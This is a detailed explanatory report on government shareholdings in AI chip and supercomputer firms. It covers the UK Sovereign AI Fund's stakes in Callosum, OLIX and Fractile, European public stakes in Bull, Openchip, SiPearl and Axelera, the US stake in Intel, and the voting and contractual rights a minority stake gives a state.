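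The Sovereign AI Fund uses public money to buy shares in young companies. Like other venture capital funds, it expects many of them to fail and relies on a few big successes for its profit. It began with £500 million in April 2026. The October Budget added £140 million and a new focus on physical and industrial AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). Before the Budget, Ingham had reported an increase of only £60 million.

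The fund, called Sovereign AI, makes individual investments that are small by the standards of AI companies. On its website it offers £1 million to £10 million, although the site's search-engine description gives a maximum of £20 million. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) gives £5–10 million as the general range and reports that the fund usually joins seed and Series A rounds, a start-up's first fundraisings.

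The £500 million would pay for 50 investments of £10 million each, but the real number may be much lower. At the launch, the UK government also promised £282 million to support research and development, without making clear whether this comes out of the £500 million. If it does, only £218 million is left for shares.

The fund also offers things that private investors can't. A company it invests in gets visa decisions within one working day and ten free visas for research staff, and can apply for time on the AIRR's supercomputers. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, adds that the fund pays the legal fees of overseas start-ups that want to become UK companies.

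The state can also be a customer of AI chip firms. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes a scheme for ordering new AI products from start-ups and other small firms. One of the first four competitions is for technology that makes public AI computers more efficient, so a chip company could win a contract through the scheme as well as sell chips to the AIRR.

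### Callosum, OLIX and Fractile

| Company | Investment announced | Product | Size of the whole funding round | Reported value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | 16 April 2026 | Software that runs different chips together | Undisclosed | None |
| OLIX | 30 July 2026 | Inference chips and complete systems | A nine-figure sum | More than $1 billion |
| Fractile | 11 November 2026 | Inference chips and software | $720 million | More than £5 billion |

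Callosum was the fund's first investment. Its software divides AI work among several types of chip while the work is running, as Sovereign AI's *Our first investment* (2026) explains. The AIRR's planned mixed-chip supercomputer needs such software, so the government could become Callosum's customer as well as its shareholder. Callosum was still small when the fund invested, having previously raised £7.5 million, according to InforCapital's *First investment from the UK’s £500m Sovereign AI Fund announced*.

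OLIX was much further along when the state invested. It designs the chips, the links between them and the software that coordinates them, according to Sovereign AI (2026). Private investors had put in $220 million earlier in the year, which took the company's value above $1 billion less than two years after its founding. The state joined the next round, and *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes this as the fund's fifth equity investment.

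Fractile is the largest of the three. The investment firms Accel, Factorial Funds and Founders Fund led its £165 million round in May 2026, according to City AM's *Fractile lands $220m as ministers hail ‘vote of confidence’ in UK AI*. Six months later Fractile raised more than three times as much, this time with the Sovereign AI Fund and the British Business Bank taking part. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) puts the company's value at over £5 billion. Fractile plans to ship its first products in 2027.

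The fund's other investments are mostly in companies that use AI or build models. They include the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs; Ineffable Intelligence, which develops AI that learns from its own experience; and Agon, which builds simulations for training military AI. Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers* also lists CuspAI, which uses AI to design materials. Including the three in hardware, the fund has made at least seven investments.

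### How large the stakes could be

The fund does not comment on individual investments because it considers the figures commercially sensitive, as the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* (2026) explains. But the published valuations still put limits on the possible stakes. When a company issues new shares, an investor's stake is

stake = amount invested ÷ value of the company after the round

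Fractile is valued at £5 billion, so the fund's usual maximum of £10 million would buy 0.2% of the company, and £20 million would buy 0.4%. OLIX was worth at least $1 billion, or roughly £750 million, so £10 million would have bought no more than about 1.3%. A stake in Callosum could be larger. If the company were worth £50 million, a hypothetical figure, £5 million would buy 10%.

These percentages shrink when a company issues more shares to later investors, unless the fund buys some of them too.

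Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* relays a story in *The Telegraph*, published before the deal, that suggested a much bigger investment of "hundreds of millions of pounds". Taken literally, this means at least £200 million, which is 40% of the fund's original £500 million and twenty times its usual maximum investment. If the £282 million for research and development also comes out of that £500 million, the investment would have used nearly all the money left for buying shares before the Budget increase.

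The £200 million figure also looks too large for the round. EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026) names four private firms as lead investors (Thrive Capital, Lightspeed, Redpoint and Founders Fund) and notes that the government did not disclose how much either public investor contributed. If the fund had invested £200 million, it would have supplied nearly two-fifths of the roughly £530 million raised, and it would be odd for such a large investor not to be among the leads.

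Still, *The Telegraph* clearly had good information about the deal. It expected a round of about $700 million at a valuation of £4.8 billion, and both figures were close. The most likely explanation is that somebody confused the size of the round with the fund's contribution to it. Adding the British Business Bank's money would be unlikely to bring the total to "hundreds of millions" either, since in June the bank described a £150 million commitment as its largest ever.

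Even if the report was right, £200 million would have bought only about 4% of Fractile. The round's investors together got roughly a tenth of the company.

The size of the government's stake may soon become public, because UK private companies have to list their shareholders and the number of shares each holds in filings to Companies House, the public register of companies. Those filings should show the percentage the state owns, though not necessarily the price it paid.

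A stake this small also limits the public's share of any profits. If the fund paid £10 million and Fractile's value rose tenfold with no new shares issued, the stake would be worth £100 million. That would be an excellent return for a venture fund, but less than the £146.8 million the government has agreed to spend on new chips from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai.

It is also hard to see what a £10 million investment would have changed, since it would have been about 2% of a funding round that private investors were keen to join. Sovereign AI explains in its strategy, *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), that it usually invests early because its money can make more difference then. That reasoning fits Callosum well but Fractile poorly, although state backing could still help Fractile win customers.

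### The British Business Bank

The state-owned British Business Bank helps smaller companies get finance. It normally invests in venture funds, which then choose the companies, but it can also invest directly, as it did in Fractile and Ineffable Intelligence alongside the Sovereign AI Fund.

The British Business Bank's biggest planned contribution to AI hardware is up to £150 million for Playground Global's new British fund. In June 2026 this still depended on legal negotiations and due diligence (checks on the firm and its plans), according to the bank's *Silicon Valley deeptech VC Playground Global to launch in the UK* (2026).

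In an arrangement like this, the bank promises a sum, which the fund manager usually collects in stages as it finds companies to invest in. The manager chooses the companies and votes the shares. If the fund raised £400 million in total, the bank's £150 million would give it 37.5% of the fund. If the fund then bought 10% of a chip designer, the bank would indirectly own 3.75% of the designer, before the manager's fees, and would have no shareholder vote of its own.

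The fund will back companies that have proved their technology and need money to grow, with a particular focus on hardware. Playground also invests in quantum computing, robotics and engineered biology, so not all the money will go to AI chips.

The bank is deliberately choosing an American manager because it wants experienced US investors to open British funds. Its reason is that British companies often turn to foreign capital or sell to overseas buyers when they need large sums. Playground has relevant expertise, and one of its partners is Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel. But the choice also lets a foreign firm decide which British hardware companies get the public money.

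Playground may also have a conflict of interest. It already owns part of d-Matrix, an American company that designs inference chips and therefore competes with Fractile and OLIX. A British chip designer might hesitate to show its plans to an investor with a stake in a rival. Venture firms often face this problem, and they usually keep information separate or decline to invest in direct competitors. But declining would rule out some of the companies the British fund should help.

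### Who decides on an investment

Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and risk appetite (how much loss they will accept in pursuit of a return) and answer to Parliament for it, but they don't choose the companies. AI minister Kanishka Narayan explained this in two written answers in May 2026, which Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) and a companion page reproduce.

The government takes the shares through British Technology Investments Ltd (BTI), a company it already owned. BTI's board has delegated most decisions to an investment committee, which the fund's managing partner chairs. The committee can commit money up to a set limit, which Narayan did not give. The managing partner is a civil servant and takes no part in decisions that involve their own personal or financial interests.

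BTI's board can decide exceptional cases itself, as Narayan explained in the second answer on Parallel Parliament. A £200 million investment in Fractile would surely have been one.

The committee reports to the board every month on its decisions and how the companies are doing. It also reports to a separate strategy board, which oversees the whole Sovereign AI programme, including the support that doesn't involve shares.

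This structure protects the fund from some political pressure, since a minister can't simply order it to buy shares in a factory in a marginal constituency. It also allows quick decisions. James Wise, the fund's chair at its launch, told investors who expected a state fund to be slow that it could meet a company's founders on a Monday, carry out due diligence on Tuesday and decide on Wednesday, according to Tech.eu. But one day is very little time for due diligence, and this timetable leaves hardly any time to negotiate special conditions for the public.

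BTI belonged to DSIT before that department was broken up. The Cabinet Office has since published the fund's investment announcements, so it is probably now responsible for the fund. But it announced the Fractile deal jointly with the business department, and it is unclear from the announcements which of the two now owns BTI.

### The published terms

The fund invests on "market terms", meaning it pays about the same price per share as private investors and signs broadly the same agreement. One or more lead investors usually negotiate that agreement with the company, and the rest accept it or stay out. Fractile's round had four private leads, so the state probably accepted the terms they negotiated.

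The requirements differ for each kind of support. The table combines ministers' statements with the details in Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*.

| Support | Published requirements and terms |
|---|---|
| Shares | Market terms, due diligence and compliance with UK law |
| Time on AIRR supercomputers | Substantial AI research in the UK and, for some companies, a right of first refusal for the fund |
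| Government contracts for new AI products | UK registration and AI development in the UK, with the supplier keeping its intellectual property |
| Visa costs | Research and development jobs based in the UK |

The clearest links to Britain are therefore in the conditions attached to support other than shares. Even those conditions concern where a company works or is registered, and a company with a foreign parent could meet many of them.

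The government says the companies it invests in are "firmly anchored" in the UK. The Cabinet Office says this means having the founders, the leadership, the operating headquarters or a large proportion of the staff in Britain. Any one of these is enough. The test applies only to a company's current situation, so a company that passes it in 2026 could move its headquarters in 2028 without breaking a promise.

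Narayan listed growing and anchoring important AI companies in the UK as one of the government's measures of the fund's value for money, along with attracting private capital and strengthening the wider industry. If Fractile left for California, the fund would have failed on the anchoring measure, but Fractile would owe the state nothing unless its investment agreement provided for it.

### The dispute over conditions and American ownership

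In July 2026, Tom Darling of The New Contract published in the *New Statesman* what the organisation had learned about the fund by asking the government under freedom of information law. *Who owns the future?* reported that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were American-owned. The government had also attached no conditions to the investments, which in Darling's view left it "helpless" to stop the companies relocating or selling themselves to a large technology company.

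The article summarises the government's replies without quoting them, and it doesn't define "US-owned". The fund had backed ten companies before OLIX. If the replies covered all ten, "more than a third" means at least four. But six of the ten had received computing time, not investment, so the state may have no shares in some of the American-owned companies.

The definition of an American company could change the result considerably. A company might count as American because an American group controls it, because American investors hold most of its shares, or because its parent company is registered in the United States. For example, Alphabet, Google's parent company, created Isomorphic Labs. Many start-ups with British founders and staff register an American parent to make raising money there easier. The fund's offer to pay for moves to a UK company suggests that it expected such cases.

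"No conditions" can't be literally true either, because every share purchase comes with a contract. Darling presumably means that the government imposed no special public-interest conditions, for instance on jobs, tax residence or intellectual property. That would be consistent with all its statements about investing on market terms.

The replies also predate the Fractile deal and probably the OLIX one, so they are likely to cover only Callosum among the three hardware companies. The government could have agreed different terms with the other two, though there is no sign that it did.

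The state also has somewhat more power than Darling suggests. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block a takeover that threatens national security, even if the government owns no shares. Buyers must notify the government in advance in certain sectors, including artificial intelligence and computing hardware. This power is useful against a hostile or risky buyer, but it would not stop a company from gradually hiring its new engineers in another country.

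### The government's answer

Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the House of Lords on 1 June 2026 that the fund aimed to reduce "strategic dependence" and give the UK a stake in the AI economy, according to the record on Parallel Parliament. The government says the fund was never meant to make Britain self-sufficient or replace foreign cloud companies. The fund's stated aim is to build a "sovereign edge" in a few areas where British companies can lead, rather than to protect the whole industry.

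Lloyd had already said in an April written answer, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the fund "operates on a commercial basis" and carries out due diligence before it invests. That addresses concerns about wasting money better than it addresses Darling's point, because a commercial investor checks whether a company is likely to succeed and would count a sale to Google at a high price as a success.

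In June, Lord Ranger, a Conservative peer, asked Lloyd what would keep AI companies headquartered in the UK once they needed large sums to grow. She pointed to public computing, government purchasing and AI Growth Zones, all of which make Britain more attractive. She did not mention any power to make a company keep its headquarters in the UK.

Relying on incentives makes commercial sense because good start-ups can choose their investors. Fractile had hundreds of millions of pounds on offer from private firms, so it had little reason to accept a ban on moving or selling in exchange for another £10 million. A fund that insisted on such terms might end up mainly with companies that nobody else wanted. The ban could also lower the price future buyers would pay, which would hurt the state along with the other shareholders.

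This argument is weaker for a small company like Callosum, where £5–10 million could be most of a funding round, and when the state offers something that is hard to get elsewhere. The December chip contracts average about £49 million each, nearly five times the fund's usual maximum. The government has more power to bargain for a chip company to keep its engineers in Britain when it orders the company's chips than when it buys its shares.

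The fund cites DeepMind and Arm as British successes, and both now have foreign owners. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and kept its headquarters in London. When SoftBank bought Arm in 2016, it gave legally binding undertakings to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and at least double the British workforce within five years. SoftBank gave these undertakings under the UK's takeover rules for companies listed on the stock exchange. The British government had no stake in Arm that could have forced them, and the takeover rules normally don't apply to a private start-up such as Fractile or OLIX.

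## Which chip and supercomputer firms do the EU and its member states part-own?

The French state owns all of Bull, which builds supercomputers. The EU and several governments own minority stakes in three companies that design processors for AI or supercomputers: SiPearl in France, Openchip in Spain and Axelera AI in the Netherlands. Public investors usually announce these deals but rarely publish the percentage they own.

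| Company | Public shareholder | Date and sum | Stake | Board seats and vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bull | French state | March 2026, up to €404 million | 100% | Full control |
| Openchip | SETT, a Spanish state company | June 2026, €115.8 million | Unpublished, perhaps 14–17% | Undecided when announced |
| Openchip | Catalan government | June 2026, up to €35 million in converted loans | 5% | One permanent board member |
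| SiPearl | European Innovation Council Fund | 2023, €15 million; July 2025, undisclosed | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| SiPearl | French state, through French Tech Souveraineté | 2023 and July 2025, undisclosed | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Axelera AI | Invest-NL, a Dutch state investor | February 2026, €20 million, after an earlier investment | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Axelera AI | European Innovation Council Fund and Belgian and Italian state investors | February 2026, undisclosed, after earlier investments | Unpublished | Unpublished |

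France and Italy also jointly own just over a quarter of STMicroelectronics, a much larger chipmaker, but it mainly makes chips for cars, industry and consumer devices.

### France's purchase of Bull

Bull used to belong to Atos, a French IT group that had to sell businesses to reduce its debts. Bull, whose supercomputers Atos marketed under the Eviden brand, built JUPITER with ParTec and is now building Alice Recoque.

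The French state bought Bull mainly for military reasons. France stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 and now relies on simulations. A report on the 2026 budget by the finance committee of the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, links Bull's supercomputers to the credibility of the nuclear deterrent. The committee's rapporteur described Bull's factory in Angers as the only European-owned factory that can make such machines.

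France's initial offer covered Bull and Atos's cybersecurity products and mission-critical systems, but it expired in October 2024, according to Atos's *Update on ongoing discussions with the French state* (2024). The state then settled for a golden share while the talks continued.

Atos' *Bull SA issues preferred share to the French State* (2024) describes the rights attached to the share. The state could send representatives to Bull's governing bodies, initially without voting rights, and certain decisions needed its approval in advance. It could also buy the sensitive activities if another investor's stake in Atos or Bull reached 10%, or any further multiple of 10%, and the parties couldn't agree on how to protect French interests.

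French law has two kinds of golden share, according to the Sénat committee. Bull issued the first kind, a preference share, which is an ordinary company-law instrument that an extraordinary shareholders' meeting must approve. The second kind is a "specific share", which the state can create by decree from a single ordinary share it already owns. The state can do this only in certain companies, and it must show that the share protects essential interests such as public security or defence.

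France signed a contract to buy the whole business on 31 July 2025 and completed the purchase on 31 March 2026. Atos Group (2026) puts the price at up to €404 million, including €104 million in earn-outs, which are paid only if certain conditions are met later. These figures are enterprise values, which account for the company's debt and cash, so the payment for the shares themselves may differ.

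Bull's price looks low beside the valuations of the British start-ups. Bull (2026) reports more than 3,000 staff and about €720 million of revenue in 2025, yet the company's maximum price is less than a tenth of the reported value of Fractile, which has not shipped a product. Investors in Fractile are betting on very fast growth. Bull builds supercomputers, an established business with demanding customers, and much of the price of each machine presumably goes to the chip supplier.

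In August 2026 Bull won a €387.8 million contract for an AI supercomputer in Finland (Boursorama, *Supercalculateur*, 2026), equal to more than half its 2025 revenue. In October it opened a new production building in Angers. *"On ne pouvait pas décaler", comment Bull a reconstruit son usine* (Boero, 2026) puts the cost at €80 million and reports that the building doubles the site's capacity and opens it to Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. The building opened only six months after the purchase, so the work must have begun under Atos, and state ownership can hardly explain it.

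The Finnish machine is part of the EuroHPC programme and will use AMD accelerators, according to Rahmoune's *Supercalculateurs : le géant français Bull décroche un contrat à 400 millions d'euros* (2026).

The purchase makes France both a buyer and a supplier in some EuroHPC contracts. It has a seat on the JU's Governing Board, helps pay for Alice Recoque and owns Bull, the company building it. That doesn't mean Bull wins contracts unfairly, but it gives rivals such as HPE more reason to watch closely how contracts are awarded.

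### Spain's minority stake in Openchip

Openchip designs energy-efficient chips for AI and supercomputing. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center and GTD, a Catalan engineering group, founded it in 2021. It has about 300 employees, uses the open RISC-V standard and leaves manufacturing to other companies.

On 29 June 2026, the Spanish cabinet authorised an investment of €115,768,421.05 in Openchip, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *SETT invierte en Openchip para impulsar el diseño de chips* (2026). The buyer is SETT, the state company that is also in Spain's gigafactory consortium. SETT is using money from the EU's pandemic recovery programme, which Spain must spend in line with its national recovery plan.

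The ministry did not publish the size of the stake. Ara's *The Spanish government enters the shareholding of Openchip* estimates it from a deal that the Catalan government made the same month. Catalonia had lent the company up to €35 million and agreed to convert the loans into 5% of the shares. If €35 million buys 5%, the company is worth

€35 million ÷ 0.05 = €700 million

and SETT's €115.8 million would buy about 16.5%.

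This calculation assumes the €700 million already includes SETT's money. If it doesn't, Openchip is worth about €816 million after the investment, and SETT gets only about 14%. Lenders who convert loans into shares often get a discount. If Catalonia got one, SETT paid more per share and its stake is even smaller.

Catalonia has a smaller stake than the central government, but it will have a permanent member on the board, as Ara's *The Generalitat enters the shareholding of the company Openchip* (2026) reports. When Spain announced its own investment a few days later, the central government's representation was still undecided. Together, the two governments may own about a fifth of Openchip, and any shares held by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public body, would add to that.

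According to an opinion column in Ara, Openchip also received a €111 million grant from the European Commission. The grant was for an Important Project of Common European Interest, though, and member states normally fund such projects themselves after the Commission approves the aid. Altogether, Openchip has received or been promised about €262 million of public money, but only the €151 million for shares gives the public a claim on its profits.

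### How the European Innovation Council Fund invests

The European Innovation Council (EIC) is an EU programme for new technology companies. It can give a company a grant, buy part of it through the EIC Fund, or do both. SiPearl, for example, had received more than €40 million from the EU by 2023, including both grants and €15 million of equity, according to Byrne in *SiPearl Targets European Supercomputer*.

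Several organisations take part in each investment. European Innovation Council's *EIC Investments* describes the process:

1. A jury assesses the company, and the Commission sets the maximum investment.
2. The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lending bank, examines the company's finances and commercial prospects and advises the fund.
3. An external fund manager decides whether to invest and negotiates the terms.
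4. The fund buys shares, or gives the company a loan or similar instrument that can convert into shares later.

The Commission appointed the external manager in 2022, after a pilot phase. Since 2024, the EIB has also temporarily held the Commission's shares in the EIC Fund on its behalf. So the EU pays for the stake in a company like SiPearl, the EIC Fund owns it, and the external manager makes the investment decisions, much as a private-sector manager would. As with Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, politicians don't choose the individual deals.

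The fund usually invests at most €10 million. A newer scheme for larger companies, the STEP Scale Up call, offers €10–30 million. The fund normally wants other investors to put in at least as much as it does, and across its portfolio it aims for three times as much. It generally accepts the valuation that private investors have set.

SiPearl raised €130 million in a Series A round with several stages. The European Investment Bank lists Atos, the British chip designer Arm, the EIC Fund and the French state among the investors in the first €90 million. StorageNewsletter's *SiPearl Raises €32 Million to Close its €130 Million Series A* (2025) reports that the EIC Fund and the French state invested again in the last stage. SiPearl's long-delayed first processor reached the laboratory in July 2026, with availability planned for the end of the year, according to Shilov's *SiPearl's long-awaited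 Rhea CPU finally gets in the lab* (2026).

Axelera AI has a wider mix of shareholders. Invest-NL's Deep Tech Fund put €20 million into the company's €210 million funding round in February 2026 (Invest-NL, *Large funding round for AI semiconductor company Axelera AI*, 2026). Axelera AI (2026) also lists the EIC Fund, Belgium's federal holding company SFPIM and the Italian state-controlled investor CDP Venture Capital. Innovation Industries, a private Dutch investor, led the round, and other private investors included BlackRock and Samsung's venture fund.

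Invest-NL supplied a little under a tenth of that money. If the round's investors together received, hypothetically, 20% of the company, Invest-NL would have gained about 2%, on top of what it already owned. No single government is likely to control Axelera, but it is unclear whether the public investors have agreed to vote together.

### Safeguards against foreign takeovers

The EIC Fund does not generally exclude foreign investors, and their money can be useful to start-ups such as Axelera, whose investors include BlackRock and Samsung. If a start-up works in certain sensitive fields, including AI and semiconductors, the Commission checks whether a purchase by a non-EU company would threaten the EU's economic security. If it finds a risk, it can have the fund add a safeguard to the investment agreement, such as a requirement to keep the headquarters in Europe.

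The published example of the headquarters rule applies only "during the investment period", so the protection would end when the fund eventually sells its shares, for instance to another investor or when the company lists on the stock market. The rule is still stronger than anything in the published terms of Britain's Sovereign AI Fund. Companies that use the STEP Scale Up scheme must also keep key assets, including intellectual property, in the EU or an associated country (a non-member that has joined the EU's research programme, such as the UK), according to the European Innovation Council.

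A second type of safeguard is a blocking minority, a stake large enough to defeat decisions that need more than a simple majority. The European Innovation Council's 2024 investment guidelines allow its fund to buy such a stake to block new investors from countries the Commission has ruled out. In such cases the fund can even invest without a private partner.

This is realistic only for fairly small companies. National laws differ, but a blocking minority is often more than a quarter or a third of the votes. For €30 million, the fund could buy a quarter of a company worth €120 million. In a company worth €700 million, the same sum would buy about 4%, so the fund would have to negotiate a veto in the contract instead.

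The Commission revised the guidelines in August 2026. ERA Portal Austria's *EC updates EIC Fund Investment Guidelines for EIC Accelerator and STEP Scaleup* (2026) lists investment safeguards and intellectual property among the updated subjects, so the details of the blocking-minority rule may have changed.

The fund can also negotiate the right to appoint a company director. That director has a duty to the company and all its shareholders, and can't simply follow the Commission's instructions.

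### Would a private investor have bought the shares?

A national government that buys shares in a company must comply with the EU's state aid rules. The main test is whether a private investor of similar size, in normal market conditions, would have invested on the same terms. If so, the purchase isn't aid, because the company has received nothing it couldn't have got on the market.

The Commission explained the test in a 2016 notice on the meaning of state aid. The easiest way to pass is to invest *pari passu*, which means at the same time as private investors, on the same terms and with the same risk. The private contribution must be large enough to matter, since a token investment from a friendly company would prove little. A government that invests alone can instead rely on a comparison with similar deals or a business plan that predicts a high enough return, but it needs this evidence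 before it invests.

A government may buy shares for the sake of jobs, sovereignty and nuclear deterrence, but the price it pays must make commercial sense without counting those benefits.

Axelera is the easiest case. Private investors led the funding round and Invest-NL supplied less than a tenth of the money, so Invest-NL's investment should pass the test if it bought the same shares at the same price as the private investors.

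It is harder to show that a private investor would have bought the shares in Openchip. Spain and Catalonia did not announce a private investor alongside them, and the price one public body paid is poor evidence that the other paid a fair one. According to the Ara column, Openchip received its earlier grant because the project was too risky to attract private money, which helps to justify the grant but weakens the case for the shares. Spain could answer that Openchip had made two years of progress since the grant and was a better investment by 2026.

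Using EU recovery money probably doesn't exempt SETT from the rules, because Spain chose the company. The EIC Fund differs because the EU makes the award itself.

The main question about Bull is whether France paid Atos too much. The earn-outs reduce that risk, because France pays the full price only if the agreed conditions are met.

A purchase that fails the test can still be legal if the Commission approves it as aid or if it falls under an exemption for certain kinds of support. Otherwise, the Commission can order the government to recover the aid with interest, which could ruin a start-up that has already spent the money.

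### The US government's stake in Intel

The United States has taken a much larger stake in a chip company on very different terms. In August 2025, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million new shares to the US government at $20.47 each, for a total of about $8.9 billion. This gave the government 9.9% of the company. Most of the money came from grants that Intel had been awarded under the American CHIPS Act but had not yet received, and the rest came from a programme for secure military chips.

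The government paid about 17% less than the market price that day. It got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got a five-year warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%, which discourages Intel from selling the factories but does not forbid it.

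The size of a stake does not reliably indicate the rights that come with it. Catalonia has a board member with 5% of Openchip, while the US government has none with 10% of Intel.

The US deal also turned a subsidy into shares, while Openchip gave up no shares for its €111 million grant. At a valuation of €700 million, that grant would have bought about 16% of the company. Taking shares in return for subsidies would give European taxpayers part of any profit but leave the founders and private investors with less.

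### What the revised Chips Act would change

On 3 June 2026, the Commission proposed a replacement for the EU's 2023 Chips Act. A month earlier, *EU reworks Chips Act to allow direct investment in fabs* (van Gerven, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that a draft would let the Commission invest directly in cross-border projects. Until now, the Commission has mostly coordinated national spending and approved state aid.

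The published proposal is less clear about shareholdings. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) promises a "coordinated mix of public and private investment" for strategic projects, including some in advanced chip design. That mix could mean grants, shares or both. According to the European Parliament's *Chips Act 2.0*, the proposal also keeps a Chips Fund, which is meant to help start-ups and other small companies raise capital. This mostly continues the 2023 law's Chips Fund, which invests partly through the EIC Fund.

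Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for Chips Act 2.0 including state aid control* notes that the proposal leaves the EU's state aid and competition rules in force. National governments would therefore still have to pass the private-investor test or get their aid approved.

The bigger change for companies like Openchip may be in public purchasing. The Commission wants public bodies to place early orders for advanced European chips, much as the UK is doing for the AIRR. It also wants them to consider security of supply as well as price when they buy equipment for essential services.

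## What does a shareholding let a government see and decide?

A small stake by itself gives a government very little power. Shareholders' legal rights depend mostly on how many votes they have, and £10 million buys 0.2% of a company worth £5 billion. Real influence has to come from a contract with the company, or from laws that apply whether or not the state owns shares.

Governments invest in chip designers partly to keep them at home, so a foreign takeover bid is a useful test of what a shareholding lets a government decide. Suppose Tarn, an invented British designer of inference chips, is worth £5 billion, and the Sovereign AI Fund has paid £10 million for 0.2% of it. An American company then offers £8 billion for all of Tarn. The fund would get £16 million for its shares, but could the government stop the sale?

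### Votes under company law

Shareholders take formal decisions by voting on resolutions. Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, an ordinary resolution needs a simple majority and a special resolution needs at least 75%. Each share normally carries one vote, but the company's articles of association (its internal rules) can change this.

| Share of the votes | What the holder can do alone | Cost at a £5 billion valuation |
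|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Vote and receive the annual accounts | £10 million |
| 2% | The same | £100 million |
| 5% | Make the directors call a general meeting | £250 million |
| More than 25% | Block a special resolution | More than £1.25 billion |
| More than 50% | Pass an ordinary resolution | More than £2.5 billion |
| 75% | Pass a special resolution | £3.75 billion |

The Sovereign AI Fund's entire £640 million would buy about 13% of Tarn, so the fund could not afford a statutory blocking vote in a company of this size.

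The right to call a meeting is fairly weak, because shareholders with 5% can propose a resolution, for example to remove a director, but need more than half the votes to pass it. They can also have the company send out a statement of up to 1,000 words, under the section of the Act headed *Members' power to require circulation of statements*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *What happens when a business faces shareholder rebellion* that such meetings are often a symptom of a wider breakdown in trust, particularly where a large minority investor has no board seat.

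Blocking a special resolution is more useful, because a company needs one to change its articles or reduce its share capital, as LegalVision's *What is a Special Resolution in England and Wales?* explains. Blocking one takes more than 25% of the votes cast, so a smaller stake is sometimes enough. If the owners of 76% of the shares vote, a 20% holder has about 26% of the votes cast. A 0.2% holder could block a resolution only if almost no other shares were voted.

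Even a blocking vote might not stop the takeover of Tarn. The bidder buys shares from each owner separately, so the sale doesn't need a shareholder resolution. Start-ups' articles of association tend to include a drag-along clause, which lets a specified majority force everyone else to sell on the same terms. If Tarn has one, the state could be forced to sell. Without such a clause, a bidder that has acquired 90% of the shares it offered to buy can still use the Companies Act to force the remaining shareholders to sell.

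Directors, not shareholders, run a company from day to day. Under the default rules for private companies in *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, shareholders can instruct the directors only by special resolution and have no general right to inspect the company's records. Companies can replace these rules with their own, and those backed by venture capital usually do.

In Spain, shareholders with 5% of a company can call a meeting, so Catalonia's 5% of Openchip is just enough. Directors can refuse to answer shareholders' questions if the answers would harm the company, unless shareholders with at least 25% of the capital support the request. The Spanish and Catalan governments together own about a fifth of Openchip, so they would need another shareholder's support to reach 25%.

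### How new investment shrinks a stake

When a company issues new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the whole. This effect is called dilution, and it works as follows:

stake afterwards = stake before × (company's value before the new money ÷ its value after)

If Tarn is worth £5 billion and raises another £1 billion, its value rises to £6 billion. The state's 0.2% becomes

0.2% × (5 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.17%

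The state's stake is still worth about £10 million (0.17% of £6 billion), but its share of the votes has fallen. To stay at 0.2%, the fund would have to buy 0.2% of the new shares, for £2 million. To keep a 2% stake, it would have to spend £20 million, about the most the fund offers for an entire investment.

Dilution matters more for a stake that is just large enough to block decisions. Suppose a government owns 30% of a company that sells 15% of itself to new investors in each funding round. The government has 25.5% after one round and 21.7% after two, so it loses its blocking vote in the second round. UK law gives shareholders the first chance to buy new shares issued for cash, but a private company can exclude this right in its articles of association.

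### Rights that come from a contract

Investors can negotiate more power than their votes give them, through rights written into a shareholders' agreement or the company's articles.

A board seat would give the state early news of the Tarn bid and one vote on how the directors respond, but its director generally couldn't pass confidential papers to a minister. A board observer can attend and speak but has no vote, and the directors can usually ask the observer to leave during sensitive discussions.

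Information rights are a less demanding alternative. They typically cover regular accounts, the annual budget and sometimes the business plan. Many agreements reserve them for investors whose stake is above a minimum size, so a shareholder with 0.2% may get only the information the law requires.

For the Tarn bid, the state would most want a veto over a change of owner. Venture capital agreements often give such a veto to the investors as a group, which decides by majority. The fund would have a vote in the group, but larger investors could outvote it.

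The Sovereign AI Fund is unlikely to have negotiated much more than this, since it invests on market terms. Some of its private co-investors have links to possible bidders. The Cabinet Office lists CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company, Alphabet, among Fractile's backers. If Google wanted to buy Fractile, a fund in the same corporate group would already be a shareholder, quite possibly with more shares than the British state.

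A golden share gives a government a veto over certain decisions, however small its stake. The British government's single £1 share in the defence company BAE Systems lets it veto changes to the company's rule that no foreign investor may control more than 15% of the votes. A similar share in Tarn could prevent the takeover, although private investors would probably pay less for a company they couldn't freely sell.

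EU law limits what golden shares can do, because they can discourage investment from other countries. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine, which gave ministers a broad power to refuse investors. On the same day it accepted Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies. Belgium could use them only to protect energy supplies, within strict deadlines and subject to court review.

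### Other ways to stop or shape a foreign bid

The UK's National Security and Investment Act applies whether or not the state owns shares. A buyer must get approval before taking more than 25% of a company in one of the sectors defined in *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* regulations (2021). A purchase made without approval is legally void. The government plans a separate category for semiconductors, according to the Cabinet Office's *Updates to the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2026).

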